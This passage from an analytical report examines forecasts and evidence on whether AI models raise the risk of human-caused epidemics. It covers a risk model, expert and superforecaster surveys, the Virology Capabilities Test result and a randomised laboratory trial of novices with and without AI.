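| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,000, 40,000 | 66,000, 726,000 | 66,000, 660,000 |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060, 0.0121 | 0.0020, 0.0436 | 0.0007, 0.0132 |

Adding the last row gives 0.0087 attacks a year without the AI system and 0.0688 with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%. His own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, are lower because his simulations drew each factor from a range instead of using a single value. In the simulations, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

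The table also shows that the AI system changes which group accounts for most of the expected attacks. Without it, biologists with doctorates account for about 70%, although they are a tiny share of the population. With it, science graduates account for 63%.

### Which factor matters most

Changing the factors one at a time shows what drives the increase:

| What the AI system changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
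| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.17% |
| How many people would try | 0.23% |
| Laboratory success among science graduates only | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success in all three groups | 0.81% |
| Laboratory success and how many would try | 1.4% |

Laboratory success matters most in this scenario, but the trial Righetti imagines would test only science graduates. The effect on them alone accounts for about a third of the total increase in risk. The rest depends on his assumptions that the same AI system would help the other groups and that more people would try an attack once it became easier. A sceptic could accept the trial's result, reject both assumptions, and estimate a threefold rise in risk instead of an eightfold one.

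The attack plans have no visible effect on the result, because Righetti leaves the factor for practical obstacles unchanged. He reasons that two effects roughly cancel out. People who can make a virus without AI are unusually capable, so they are good at dealing with practical obstacles. People who could make one only with AI would be less capable on average, but AI would help them plan. This is plausible, but the model therefore can't measure how much the planning help matters.

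He is least sure of a different factor, how many people would try. For science graduates, the top of his 90% range for that factor is 100 times the bottom, compared with 40 times for laboratory success, seven times for practical obstacles, and four times for both the number of people and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. His sensitivity tests lead to a similar conclusion. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

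No laboratory trial can measure how many people would try, and the other evidence is thin. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti drew on, built a database of past cases and found about two in which a science graduate might have switched to an epidemic virus. Righetti took this as two cases in 30 years, or about 0.01 per million a year. For comparison, he used publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents, which give a rate of about 0.1. His estimate of 0.03 lies between the two. Some respondents to a forecasting survey gave rates as high as 100 per million, but he suspected that they had misread the question. He may be right, but he relied on the same survey to estimate laboratory success, so a critic could fairly ask why its answers should count for one factor and not the other.

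Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it. In the sceptics' favour, the Covid-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda. This counts against the idea that attackers will turn to viruses once they see what a virus can do, though lone attackers may be different.

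Persistence also affects the result, because the estimate of laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of the people who spend a month on an attempt, 32% would still be trying after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. The survey's median respondent thought a science graduate without advanced AI had a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these figures, he finds that people who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes. An AI system that mainly helped this group would reach very few people. To raise the overall success rate much, a system would have to help beginners succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

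### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He deliberately chose experts with differing views, including Kathleen Vogel, who had written a paper called "Phantom menace or looming danger?", and Rocco Casagrande, the owner of Gryphon Scientific. FRI recommended the superforecasters without telling Righetti what they believed. Everyone estimated each factor, saw the overall answer the model implied, and could then give a different one. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

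The reviewers' median estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's. But they had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so they may have anchored on his numbers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On some factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

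The experts' answers also imply a smaller effect from AI than Righetti's do. Their median risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his estimate rose sevenfold. Their median for the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, but for expected deaths it rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Each of these is a separate median, so the ratios may not match any one expert's view. The experts and Righetti were therefore closer on how dangerous the world would be with such an AI system than on how much of that danger the system would have caused.

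The reviewers also differed from Righetti on individual factors. The median superforecaster put the number of graduates who would try at about three times his figure. Both groups thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depended on the attacker's training, whereas Righetti had used 20% for everyone. Respondents to the earlier survey had split into two camps on whether anyone already knew of a virus design that could start an epidemic. Righetti withholds much of his reasoning on this point because it could help an attacker, so outsiders can't easily check his 20%.

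### The cruxes

Neither side wrote down its cruxes as formally as the participants in FRI's 2023 project did, and nobody in these papers promised to change a particular estimate after a particular result. But their arguments imply the cruxes in this table:

| Question | What sceptics expect | What the worried side expects | What could change minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does AI help beginners in the laboratory as well as on paper? | Very little | Substantially | A randomised trial of physical work, with an internet-only control group |
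| Why do beginners fail? | They lack hand skills that words can't convey | They lack explanations and help with troubleshooting, which AI can give | A record of each failure in such a trial, and of whether advice could have prevented it |
| How soon could a beginner succeed with AI? | After a year or more, when most attackers have given up | Within three to six months | A trial long enough to compare success rates at several dates |
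| Do practical obstacles stop people who have the skill? | Usually | Not if they are determined | Authorised tests of how well suppliers screen orders and how often the authorities notice unlicensed laboratories |
| Would more people try if it were easier? | Hardly any, because bombs and guns suit attackers better | A few, and a few are enough | Police and intelligence files on why past plotters chose or abandoned biology |
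| Would a lone attacker's virus start an epidemic? | Probably not | Often enough to matter | No safe experiment exists, though specialists with access to secret evidence might narrow the range |
| Do gains at separate stages add up to a more dangerous attacker? | No, because the attacker still fails at another stage | Yes, because the gains multiply | A trial in which the same people take a harmless project through several stages |

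## The 2025 study of what AI capabilities would raise expert estimates of epidemic risk

Both sides of the biology dispute left their cruxes implicit. FRI's next study quantified some of them. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a large human-caused epidemic was in 2028, and how the risk would change if AI models gained certain capabilities. The median expert thought the risk would be five times as high if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most respondents didn't expect that until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, three months before FRI published the survey.

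### Who answered and what FRI asked

The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* included faculty from highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of the main workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The panel was stronger than FRI's 2022 panel, in which eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. FRI invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

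Every participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post that gives figures from the full study, an epidemic would also count if it did more than $1 trillion of damage.

FRI then described 13 scenarios in which AI reached a given result on a given test in the first quarter of 2026, and asked for estimates of the 2028 risk in each. Some were written tests, such as the VCT and a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. Others were hypothetical trials of what people could do with AI, such as one in which 10% or 50% of non-experts could synthesise influenza virus. In the last group of questions, FRI kept the influenza results fixed and added safeguards.

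The papers on each side had rarely been this specific. It is easier to check whether a model has outscored a given team on a given test than whether AI has become "good at biology".

### Where the experts and superforecasters disagreed

These are the median forecasts of the risk in 2028, with the increase over each group's starting figure in brackets:

| Scenario | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
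| No condition | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% (5 times) | 0.7% (1.8 times) |
| AI gives non-experts three kinds of practical help | 2.3% (7.7 times) | 3% (7.9 times) |

The last scenario produced the highest median estimates of epidemic risk. In it, AI lets 10% of non-experts synthesise influenza, writes plausible attack plans, and helps non-experts obtain dual-use DNA (DNA with both legitimate and harmful uses) 90% of the time.

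The superforecasters and experts started from nearly the same estimate. Williams reported that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had usually given lower estimates of biological risk than the experts. But most of those questions concerned much larger disasters over much longer periods, and FRI had recruited different experts, so we can't conclude that the groups have converged.

The experts and superforecasters didn't disagree much about timing either. Most experts expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the superforecasters also thought the VCT result was years away.

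The experts and superforecasters differed on what the VCT result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls the superforecasters' results "similar" to the experts'. That fits the first and last rows of the table but not the middle one, where the experts' estimate rose fivefold and the superforecasters' less than doubled. The superforecasters raised their estimate almost eightfold when told that non-experts had succeeded at practical tasks, so they seem to have doubted that a score on a written test is good evidence of what people could do. Sceptics had made the same main objection to the companies' evaluations. With only 22 superforecasters, though, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

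The experts' median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave if a model did well on the VCT, a written test. Taken literally, this is odd, because the influenza result would show directly that millions of people could make a virus. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with such a high VCT score would also help trained biologists, or help with worse viruses than influenza. Or they may have distinguished little between scenarios and given a figure a few times higher whenever AI had become more dangerous. FRI reports that several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, which is consistent with the second explanation.

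Experts estimated a higher epidemic risk if AI helped a tenth of non-experts in the laboratory and also helped with planning and materials (2.3%) than if it helped half of them in the laboratory only (1.25%). This suggests that they see an attack as a series of obstacles, as the sceptics do, and expect gains at separate stages to add up, as the worried side does.

### What safeguards would do

The experts thought that policy could undo most of the increase. FRI asked them to assume that AI companies kept the weights of their most capable models private and protected the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse). Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and remove its safeguards. FRI also asked the experts to assume that major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers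 and orders. Under these assumptions, the median estimate for the scenario in which half of non-experts can synthesise influenza fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

The 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far the same safeguards would reduce the 1.5% for the VCT. It also depends on the safeguards working together. When TIME reported on the study in July 2025, the law didn't require synthesis companies to screen orders.

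### How far individuals differed

A median can hide a great deal of disagreement. FRI's chart of the scenarios includes a 95% confidence interval around each median, but that interval shows how precisely a sample of 46 people estimates the median expert opinion, not how much the experts disagreed.

A later Forecasting Research Institute survey, which accompanied a laboratory trial, better shows the range of estimates. In it, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the probability of the same kind of outbreak in 2028. Their median was also 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

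Compared with that range, a fivefold increase is modest. Someone who starts at 0.005% and multiplies by five reaches 0.025%, which is still a twelfth of what the median person believed before considering any scenario. So although the two groups differed mainly in how they responded to the VCT scenario, individuals probably differed much more in their starting estimates. Finding out what AI can do would not remove that disagreement, because it depends on things like how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratories have accidents. (In the later survey, accidental releases counted as human-caused.)

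### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT consists of 279 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting, which virologists wrote and reviewed. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped run the test and also co-authored FRI's study. TIME reports that safety experts have long regarded troubleshooting as one of the main barriers to terrorist groups making a biological weapon. Donoughe thinks AI could make that expertise available to "many, many more people".

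SecureBio first compared AI models with individual virologists. The o3 model scored about twice the virologists' average and beat 94% of them on questions chosen for their specialities.

After FRI saw how much the VCT scenario raised the experts' estimates, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* added a comparison with virologists working in teams. The threshold in FRI's scenario was the performance of the best of five teams, which is a higher standard because a team can combine what its members know. By April 2025, o3 had reached it. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached the threshold on the long-form questions about biological threats.

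The best of five teams is a somewhat arbitrary standard. Five other teams might have produced a better or worse winner, and FRI describes the threshold as "matching" the top team in one place and "outperforming" it in another. But o3 reached the threshold so far ahead of the forecasts that these details hardly affect the timing. A slightly stronger winning team would have delayed the result by one or two model releases, not until the 2030s.

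It is less clear what the result means for the risk. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer AI model, treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The Beam model also answered only the 107 questions that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%, so its score can't be compared directly with a score on the full test.

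In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the test's makers call it an open question how performance on such tests translates into real-world risk. Still, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests when releasing models or describing how they manage risk.

It's also unclear whom a model with a high score would help. *AI and Biological Risk* takes the VCT result mainly as a sign that AI can help people who already have expertise, and the scenario with three kinds of practical help as the sign that it can help novices. A trained biologist can describe what went wrong in an experiment and judge whether the suggested remedy makes sense, while a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong. On this view, the result is stronger evidence about the few people who are nearly capable already than about the millions who aren't.

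### A crux that resolved years early

FRI asked people what they would believe if AI passed a certain test, and AI passed it almost immediately afterward. This is a rare chance to see whether experts update their beliefs as they said they would.

Take someone who gave the median expert's two answers, 0.3% with no condition and 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. The 0.3% already allowed for some chance that this would happen. For the two answers to be consistent, she can't have put that chance above 20% (0.3% divided by 1.5%). If she put it at 10%, her estimate for a world in which AI failed to match the team must have been about 0.17%:

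0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.167% ≈ 0.3%

This question was a good crux for her. On the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used in 2023, it would be worth about 7.5% of a perfect oracle, which falls between the values of the best questions for the median concerned participant and the median sceptic in that project. For a person with the superforecasters' medians, 0.38% and 0.7%, it would be worth only about 0.5% of an oracle, again assuming a 10% chance of a yes.

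The VCT result should also have pushed the two groups apart. Their medians differed by 0.08 percentage points before the result and would differ by 0.8 points after it if everyone kept to their forecasts. The opposite result would also have separated them, but by less, with the experts at about 0.17% and the superforecasters at about 0.34%. In the 2023 project's terms, the VCT is a divergent crux. The groups' initial agreement hid a disagreement about what such a test can show, which the result should have revealed.

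### Reasons to depart from a conditional forecast

An expert who wrote 1.5% should now be somewhere near 1.5%, unless she has learned something else.

The obvious excuse is that the test turned out to be easier than it looked. This can be a good reason, but it's easy to count it twice. Suppose she originally thought it equally likely that the VCT measures practical help and that it mostly measures book knowledge. She gave AI a 5% chance of matching the top team by early 2026 if the test measures practical help, and a 15% chance if it measures book knowledge. Overall, that is a 10% chance. If AI succeeds, she should be 75% confident that the test mostly measures book knowledge. Suppose she would put the epidemic risk at 0.4% in that case, and at 4.8% if the test measures practical help:

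0.75 × 0.4% + 0.25 × 4.8% = 1.5%

Her 1.5% estimate already includes a strong suspicion that any test AI could pass so soon was a poor one, so she can't cite that suspicion again to lower the estimate when o3 passes. She needs separate evidence about the test, such as a laboratory study of people with access to a high-scoring model. Her estimate could fall to 0.4% if they do no better than people without access, or rise to 4.8% if they do much better.

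Few respondents will have reasoned so carefully in a survey with 13 scenarios. Someone may have assumed the test measured what it appeared to, answered 1.5%, and realised only later that it measures less than she thought. She can reasonably call her forecast a mistake. But she probably made the same mistake about the other written tests, so she should revise those forecasts too, before AI passes them.

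The result's early arrival is another possible reason, but a weaker one than it sounds. The scenario already placed the result in the first quarter of 2026, years before most respondents expected it, and the actual result came less than a year before the scenario's date. The extra months give attackers more time to learn to use such models before 2028, but they also give governments and companies more time to respond.

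How AI matched the virologists may matter more than when. A respondent might have imagined that it could do so by 2026 only after a general leap in ability, which would also make it good at planning an attack or guiding somebody through months of laboratory work. If o3 passed the test without those abilities, she would be justified in lowering her estimate of the risk, but she would have to raise it again if later models acquired them.

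Safeguards could also justify a lower estimate. Several companies added protections to their models in 2025, and the experts had said that a full set of safeguards would remove most of the risk that AI adds. But that set included mandatory screening of orders, so the companies' protections alone don't justify the whole reduction.

She can't reasonably keep her estimate at 0.3% on the grounds that the VCT was never important, when a few months earlier she had said it would multiply the risk by five. Kahneman and Treisman did much the same when they explained away results they had agreed would count against them. To tell a fair revision from changing the standard after the fact, one can ask what she learned besides the result itself, and which result would raise her estimate now. If she names a harder test, she should say before anyone runs it how much it would move her estimate.

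Worried readers can also misuse the forecast. TIME reported in a headline that experts predicted today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The experts' forecast was about a hypothetical model that most of them expected in the 2030s, and other people applied it to today's AI by combining it with SecureBio's result. That inference is reasonable if the experts would accept that o3 is the kind of model they had in mind, but nobody had asked them. The superforecasters' figures imply a much smaller increase, less than a doubling.

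### Was anyone asked again?

In July 2025, FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted, and that this would take months. So far, the closest evidence comes from the later survey of 77 people, which FRI began after SecureBio published the VCT results.

If those respondents had shared the views of the earlier ones and updated accordingly, their median should have been between 0.7% and 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the experts' median before o3. At least three quarters of the later respondents were below 1.5%.

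This casts doubt on the conditional forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they had predicted, because the later respondents hadn't made the earlier forecast. Some may not have known about the VCT result, and others may have started from much lower estimates and updated upwards. FRI could distinguish between these explanations quite cheaply by surveying the original 68 people again. It would need to ask for their current estimate, whether they had heard about o3 and, if their estimate wasn't close to their conditional forecast, why not.

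### Objections to the numbers

Some critics will reasonably doubt that anyone can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.1% or 1%. FRI itself had found that the public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI could change enormously once people saw the odds of other rare events. A year or two without an epidemic also won't show whose estimate was right.

The ratio between a person's two answers may be more reliable than either answer alone. Someone who tends to give numbers that are too high will probably do so both times, so some of the error will cancel out. Small probabilities can also matter when the harm is this large. Going from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. On the superforecasters' figures, the increase would be at least 320.

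Hypothetical questions create a different problem. If a researcher asks how the risk would change if AI gained a dangerous-sounding ability, "not at all" can seem like the wrong answer. That could help explain why the experts gave such similar figures for very different abilities. A survey could check this by including an ability that shouldn't matter, such as passing a plant biology exam, and seeing whether estimates rise anyway.

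The choice of experts could bias the results in the same direction. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are more likely than other biologists to think that AI matters for biosecurity. The experts' median starting estimate was slightly lower than the superforecasters', but this kind of bias would show up in how strongly they reacted to the AI scenarios. Only eight of the experts worked in laboratory biology without a background in biosecurity, which is too few for a useful comparison.

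The respondents' poor forecasts of AI progress are a weaker reason to dismiss the study. The forum post *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* repeats FRI's conclusion that both groups "significantly underestimate AI progress". But a virologist can judge what would follow if a model passed a test without knowing when one will. The error matters mainly because people whose knowledge of AI is out of date may have only a vague idea of what using such a model is like.

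### Opponents side by side

The survey shares one important feature with adversarial collaborations, which is that respondents wrote down how far a specified result would move their estimates before they saw the evidence. They did not know that SecureBio was already testing AI systems on the VCT. FRI and SecureBio then produced new evidence on that question, which neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 project on AI risk had done.

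But nobody had to respond to an opponent. As Righetti points out, FRI's respondents gave their forecasts without seeing the researchers' own estimates or reasons, whereas the reviewers of his risk model read his first. FRI's approach avoided anchoring respondents on its own numbers but gave them less information. Righetti's five superforecasters had also taken part in FRI's survey, so their agreement with its results isn't independent confirmation.

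The experts and superforecasters never agreed that the VCT was a fair test. FRI chose it, and an organisation that had helped create it measured whether AI had passed. There is no sign that this distorted the result, but a sceptic who had never accepted the test had little reason to concede anything when o3 passed it.

FRI could have paired an expert whose estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with a superforecaster whose estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, and asked them what would show whether a model with a high VCT score makes people more capable. They might well have proposed giving novices a laboratory and a model that had already passed the test.

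## The laboratory trial that experts forecast before and after its results

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 77 novices access to a laboratory and some of the best AI models then available. These included o3, which had already matched the top team of virologists on the VCT. Another 76 novices had a laboratory and the internet, but no AI. After eight weeks, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group had completed all three core tasks.

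FRI had asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict this result, and most expected far more successes with AI. Three months later, it told them the result and asked again about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. None of FRI's earlier projects had asked the same people for estimates before and after an experiment.

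### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned them to the two groups. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block answers to dangerous questions, were turned off.

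Participants came in for up to 39 sessions of four hours each and worked alone, without technical help from the staff. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and the main result was the share of participants who completed all three.

The trial had several of the safeguards that Kahneman wanted in an adversarial collaboration. Active Site registered the main outcome before the work began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, who had also reviewed Righetti's risk model, and Righetti himself was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, was one of three funders and had a representative on the board, but it had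 no authority over the design. Active Site lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either side.

### The results by task

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports success rates, from which we can work out the numbers of people:

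| Task | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, and the AI group also finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks, there would still be a roughly 19% chance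 that at least one would look significant.

The AI group's advantage in virus production partly reflects its advantage in cell culture. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and more of the AI group did. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 (26%) with AI and nine of 42 (21%) without it also succeeded at virus production.

The researchers also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. A statistical model that accounts for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

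### What nine successes can exclude

So few people succeeded that one or two different outcomes could have reversed the main result. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other group, the AI group would have led five to four, and the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

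Active Site had expected participants to find the trial much easier. Based on pilot work, it predicted that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The pilot estimate for cell culture, a 53% success rate without AI, was accurate. But the actual rate was 18% for molecular cloning, compared with an estimate of 58.5%, and 12% for virus production, compared with an estimate of 42%.

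At the success rates that Active Site found, the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the increase only 36% of the time. It would detect a rise to about 17% in 73% of cases. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Even if AI doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, the AI group would do worse than the internet group about one time in twelve.

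The trial can rule out a large effect, though. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. A fivefold improvement on 6.6% would have produced about 25 successes in the AI group, which had four. The AI system in Righetti's risk model raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten points, which is also outside the interval. His imagined trial is longer and has a harder task, so this isn't a direct test of his scenario, but it would be hard to argue that the models of mid-2025 already gave that much help.

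To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a decision they made after seeing the results. The model estimates the effect on each task partly from the effects on the others, and allows for some people being better at everything. It puts the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. (The upper limit happens to be the same as the one for the main result, but it comes from a different calculation.)

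In the same model, AI makes people an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks together, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 1.42 estimate across three tasks would instead suggest that AI makes them almost three times as likely to complete all three. One reason for the gap is that AI didn't seem to help people finish molecular cloning, and anyone who failed at that failed overall. The worried side in the biology dispute may still be right to expect gains at separate stages to multiply, but that requires a gain at every stage, including the hardest.

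### Why AI helped so little

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

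This fits the sceptics' view that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words and that video conveys better than text, but the pattern across tasks doesn't fit it well. Biologists often cite cell culture as a skill that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without one. It was also where AI seemed to help most. In molecular cloning, the models made mistakes about facts that can be written down. They often recommended the wrong materials, and although the AI group made its first requests sooner, it asked for the right materials at about the same rate as the internet group. Joe Torres, another senior author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

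So at least some of the failures came from a lack of correct explicit knowledge, which AI developers can fix more easily than a lack of manual skill. Novices would also struggle to notice such errors. Four hours of training may not have been enough to teach people how to get good answers, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models can comment on photographs. But the people who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

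### What forecasters had predicted

Active Site contacted FRI in August 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone had announced the results. These are their median forecasts of how many people would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
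| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecasters' main mistake was overestimating how much AI would help. Their 12% forecast for the internet group was reasonable. It implies about nine successes, but if it were correct, a trial of this size would produce five or fewer about 9% of the time. Their 27% forecast for the AI group was much less accurate. It implies about 21 successes, and if it were correct, the chance of four or fewer would be less than one in a million. Even if the true rate were the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be less than 1 in 200.

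The virologists made a different mistake. Their medians imply that AI would increase success by only a third, which is the smallest effect by ratio and very close to the Bayesian estimate. They went wrong by expecting nearly a third of untrained people to succeed with the internet alone. In the published dispute, it is usually people with laboratory experience who warn that beginners will struggle. These virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is at first, or they may have pictured the tasks as simpler than they were. (Each figure is a separate median, so the ratios may not match any one person's view.)

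The superforecasters came closest, but the evidence that they are better at this kind of forecast is weak. FRI found no statistically significant difference between them and the two groups of experts on either forecast (p = 0.727 for the internet group and p = 0.239 for the AI group). The difference between virologists and everyone else came closer to significance (p = 0.179 and p = 0.065). FRI also drew repeated random samples from its respondents, and in more than 75% of them superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. FRI calls this ordering robust, but a ranking that could change in almost a quarter of samples is not very secure.

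Another problem, which a bigger survey would not solve, is that all of these forecasts concern one trial, and its results were low. Anyone who tends to expect little from novices and AI would have done well, even without thinking carefully. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' low expectations of AI made them less accurate than the experts about its benchmark scores. To tell good judgement from a habit of guessing low, FRI would need forecasts of several trials, including some with surprisingly high results.

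### Who changed their estimate

FRI asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

| | Lowered | Kept | Raised | Median before | Median after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who answered twice (65) | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
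| The most accurate forecasters of the trial (15) | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The most common response was not to update, but about three quarters of the 35 people who did lowered their forecasts. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the 35 updated independently, though FRI had shown them one another's forecasts.

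Keeping the same estimate could be reasonable. Forecasters had little reason to change theirs if they thought that most of the risk came from laboratory accidents or state programmes, or if they had expected the 77 novices using a chatbot to fail. The nine people who raised their estimates could have been reasonable too. Anyone who had thought that almost no untrained person could complete these tasks would have learned that about one in 17 could. The nine might also have been reacting to other forecasters' higher estimates or to newer AI models, as three months had passed.

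The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the result, a smaller drop than the forecasters' other answers suggest. FRI had also asked them about an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median risk estimate was about 2.3 times as high if 25% of people succeeded with AI as if only 5% did. The real result differed from expectations by a similar amount, since the median forecaster expected 27% to succeed with AI and 5.2% did. If we use the imagined repeat as a rough guide, the 0.3% estimate should have fallen to about 0.13%. These are again separate medians, and the imagined repeat was a different trial, so the comparison can't show that any individual was inconsistent.

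FRI scored every forecaster on 12 questions about the trial. Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters (40%) lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). If people lowered their estimates only because the trial surprised them, the most accurate forecasters should have done so less often, since they should have been less surprised. The groups are so small that they could hide a real difference, but something other than surprise may have contributed, such as seeing that other people's estimates were lower or thinking about the question a second time.

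FRI reports that people revised their forecasts of an outbreak much less than their forecasts about novices completing the whole process of making a virus. We should expect this if the trial bears directly on what novices can do and only indirectly on the chance of an outbreak.

### Imagined trials and future repeats

These were the median estimates of the outbreak risk in 2028 for different results of the imagined 2026 trial:

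| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median risk |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (with 5% in the internet group) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A tenfold increase in success raises the risk only a little over fourfold. Most respondents thought that success at the core tasks would closely track the ability to make an influenza virus. They seem to have seen a weaker connection between being able to make a virus and causing an epidemic.

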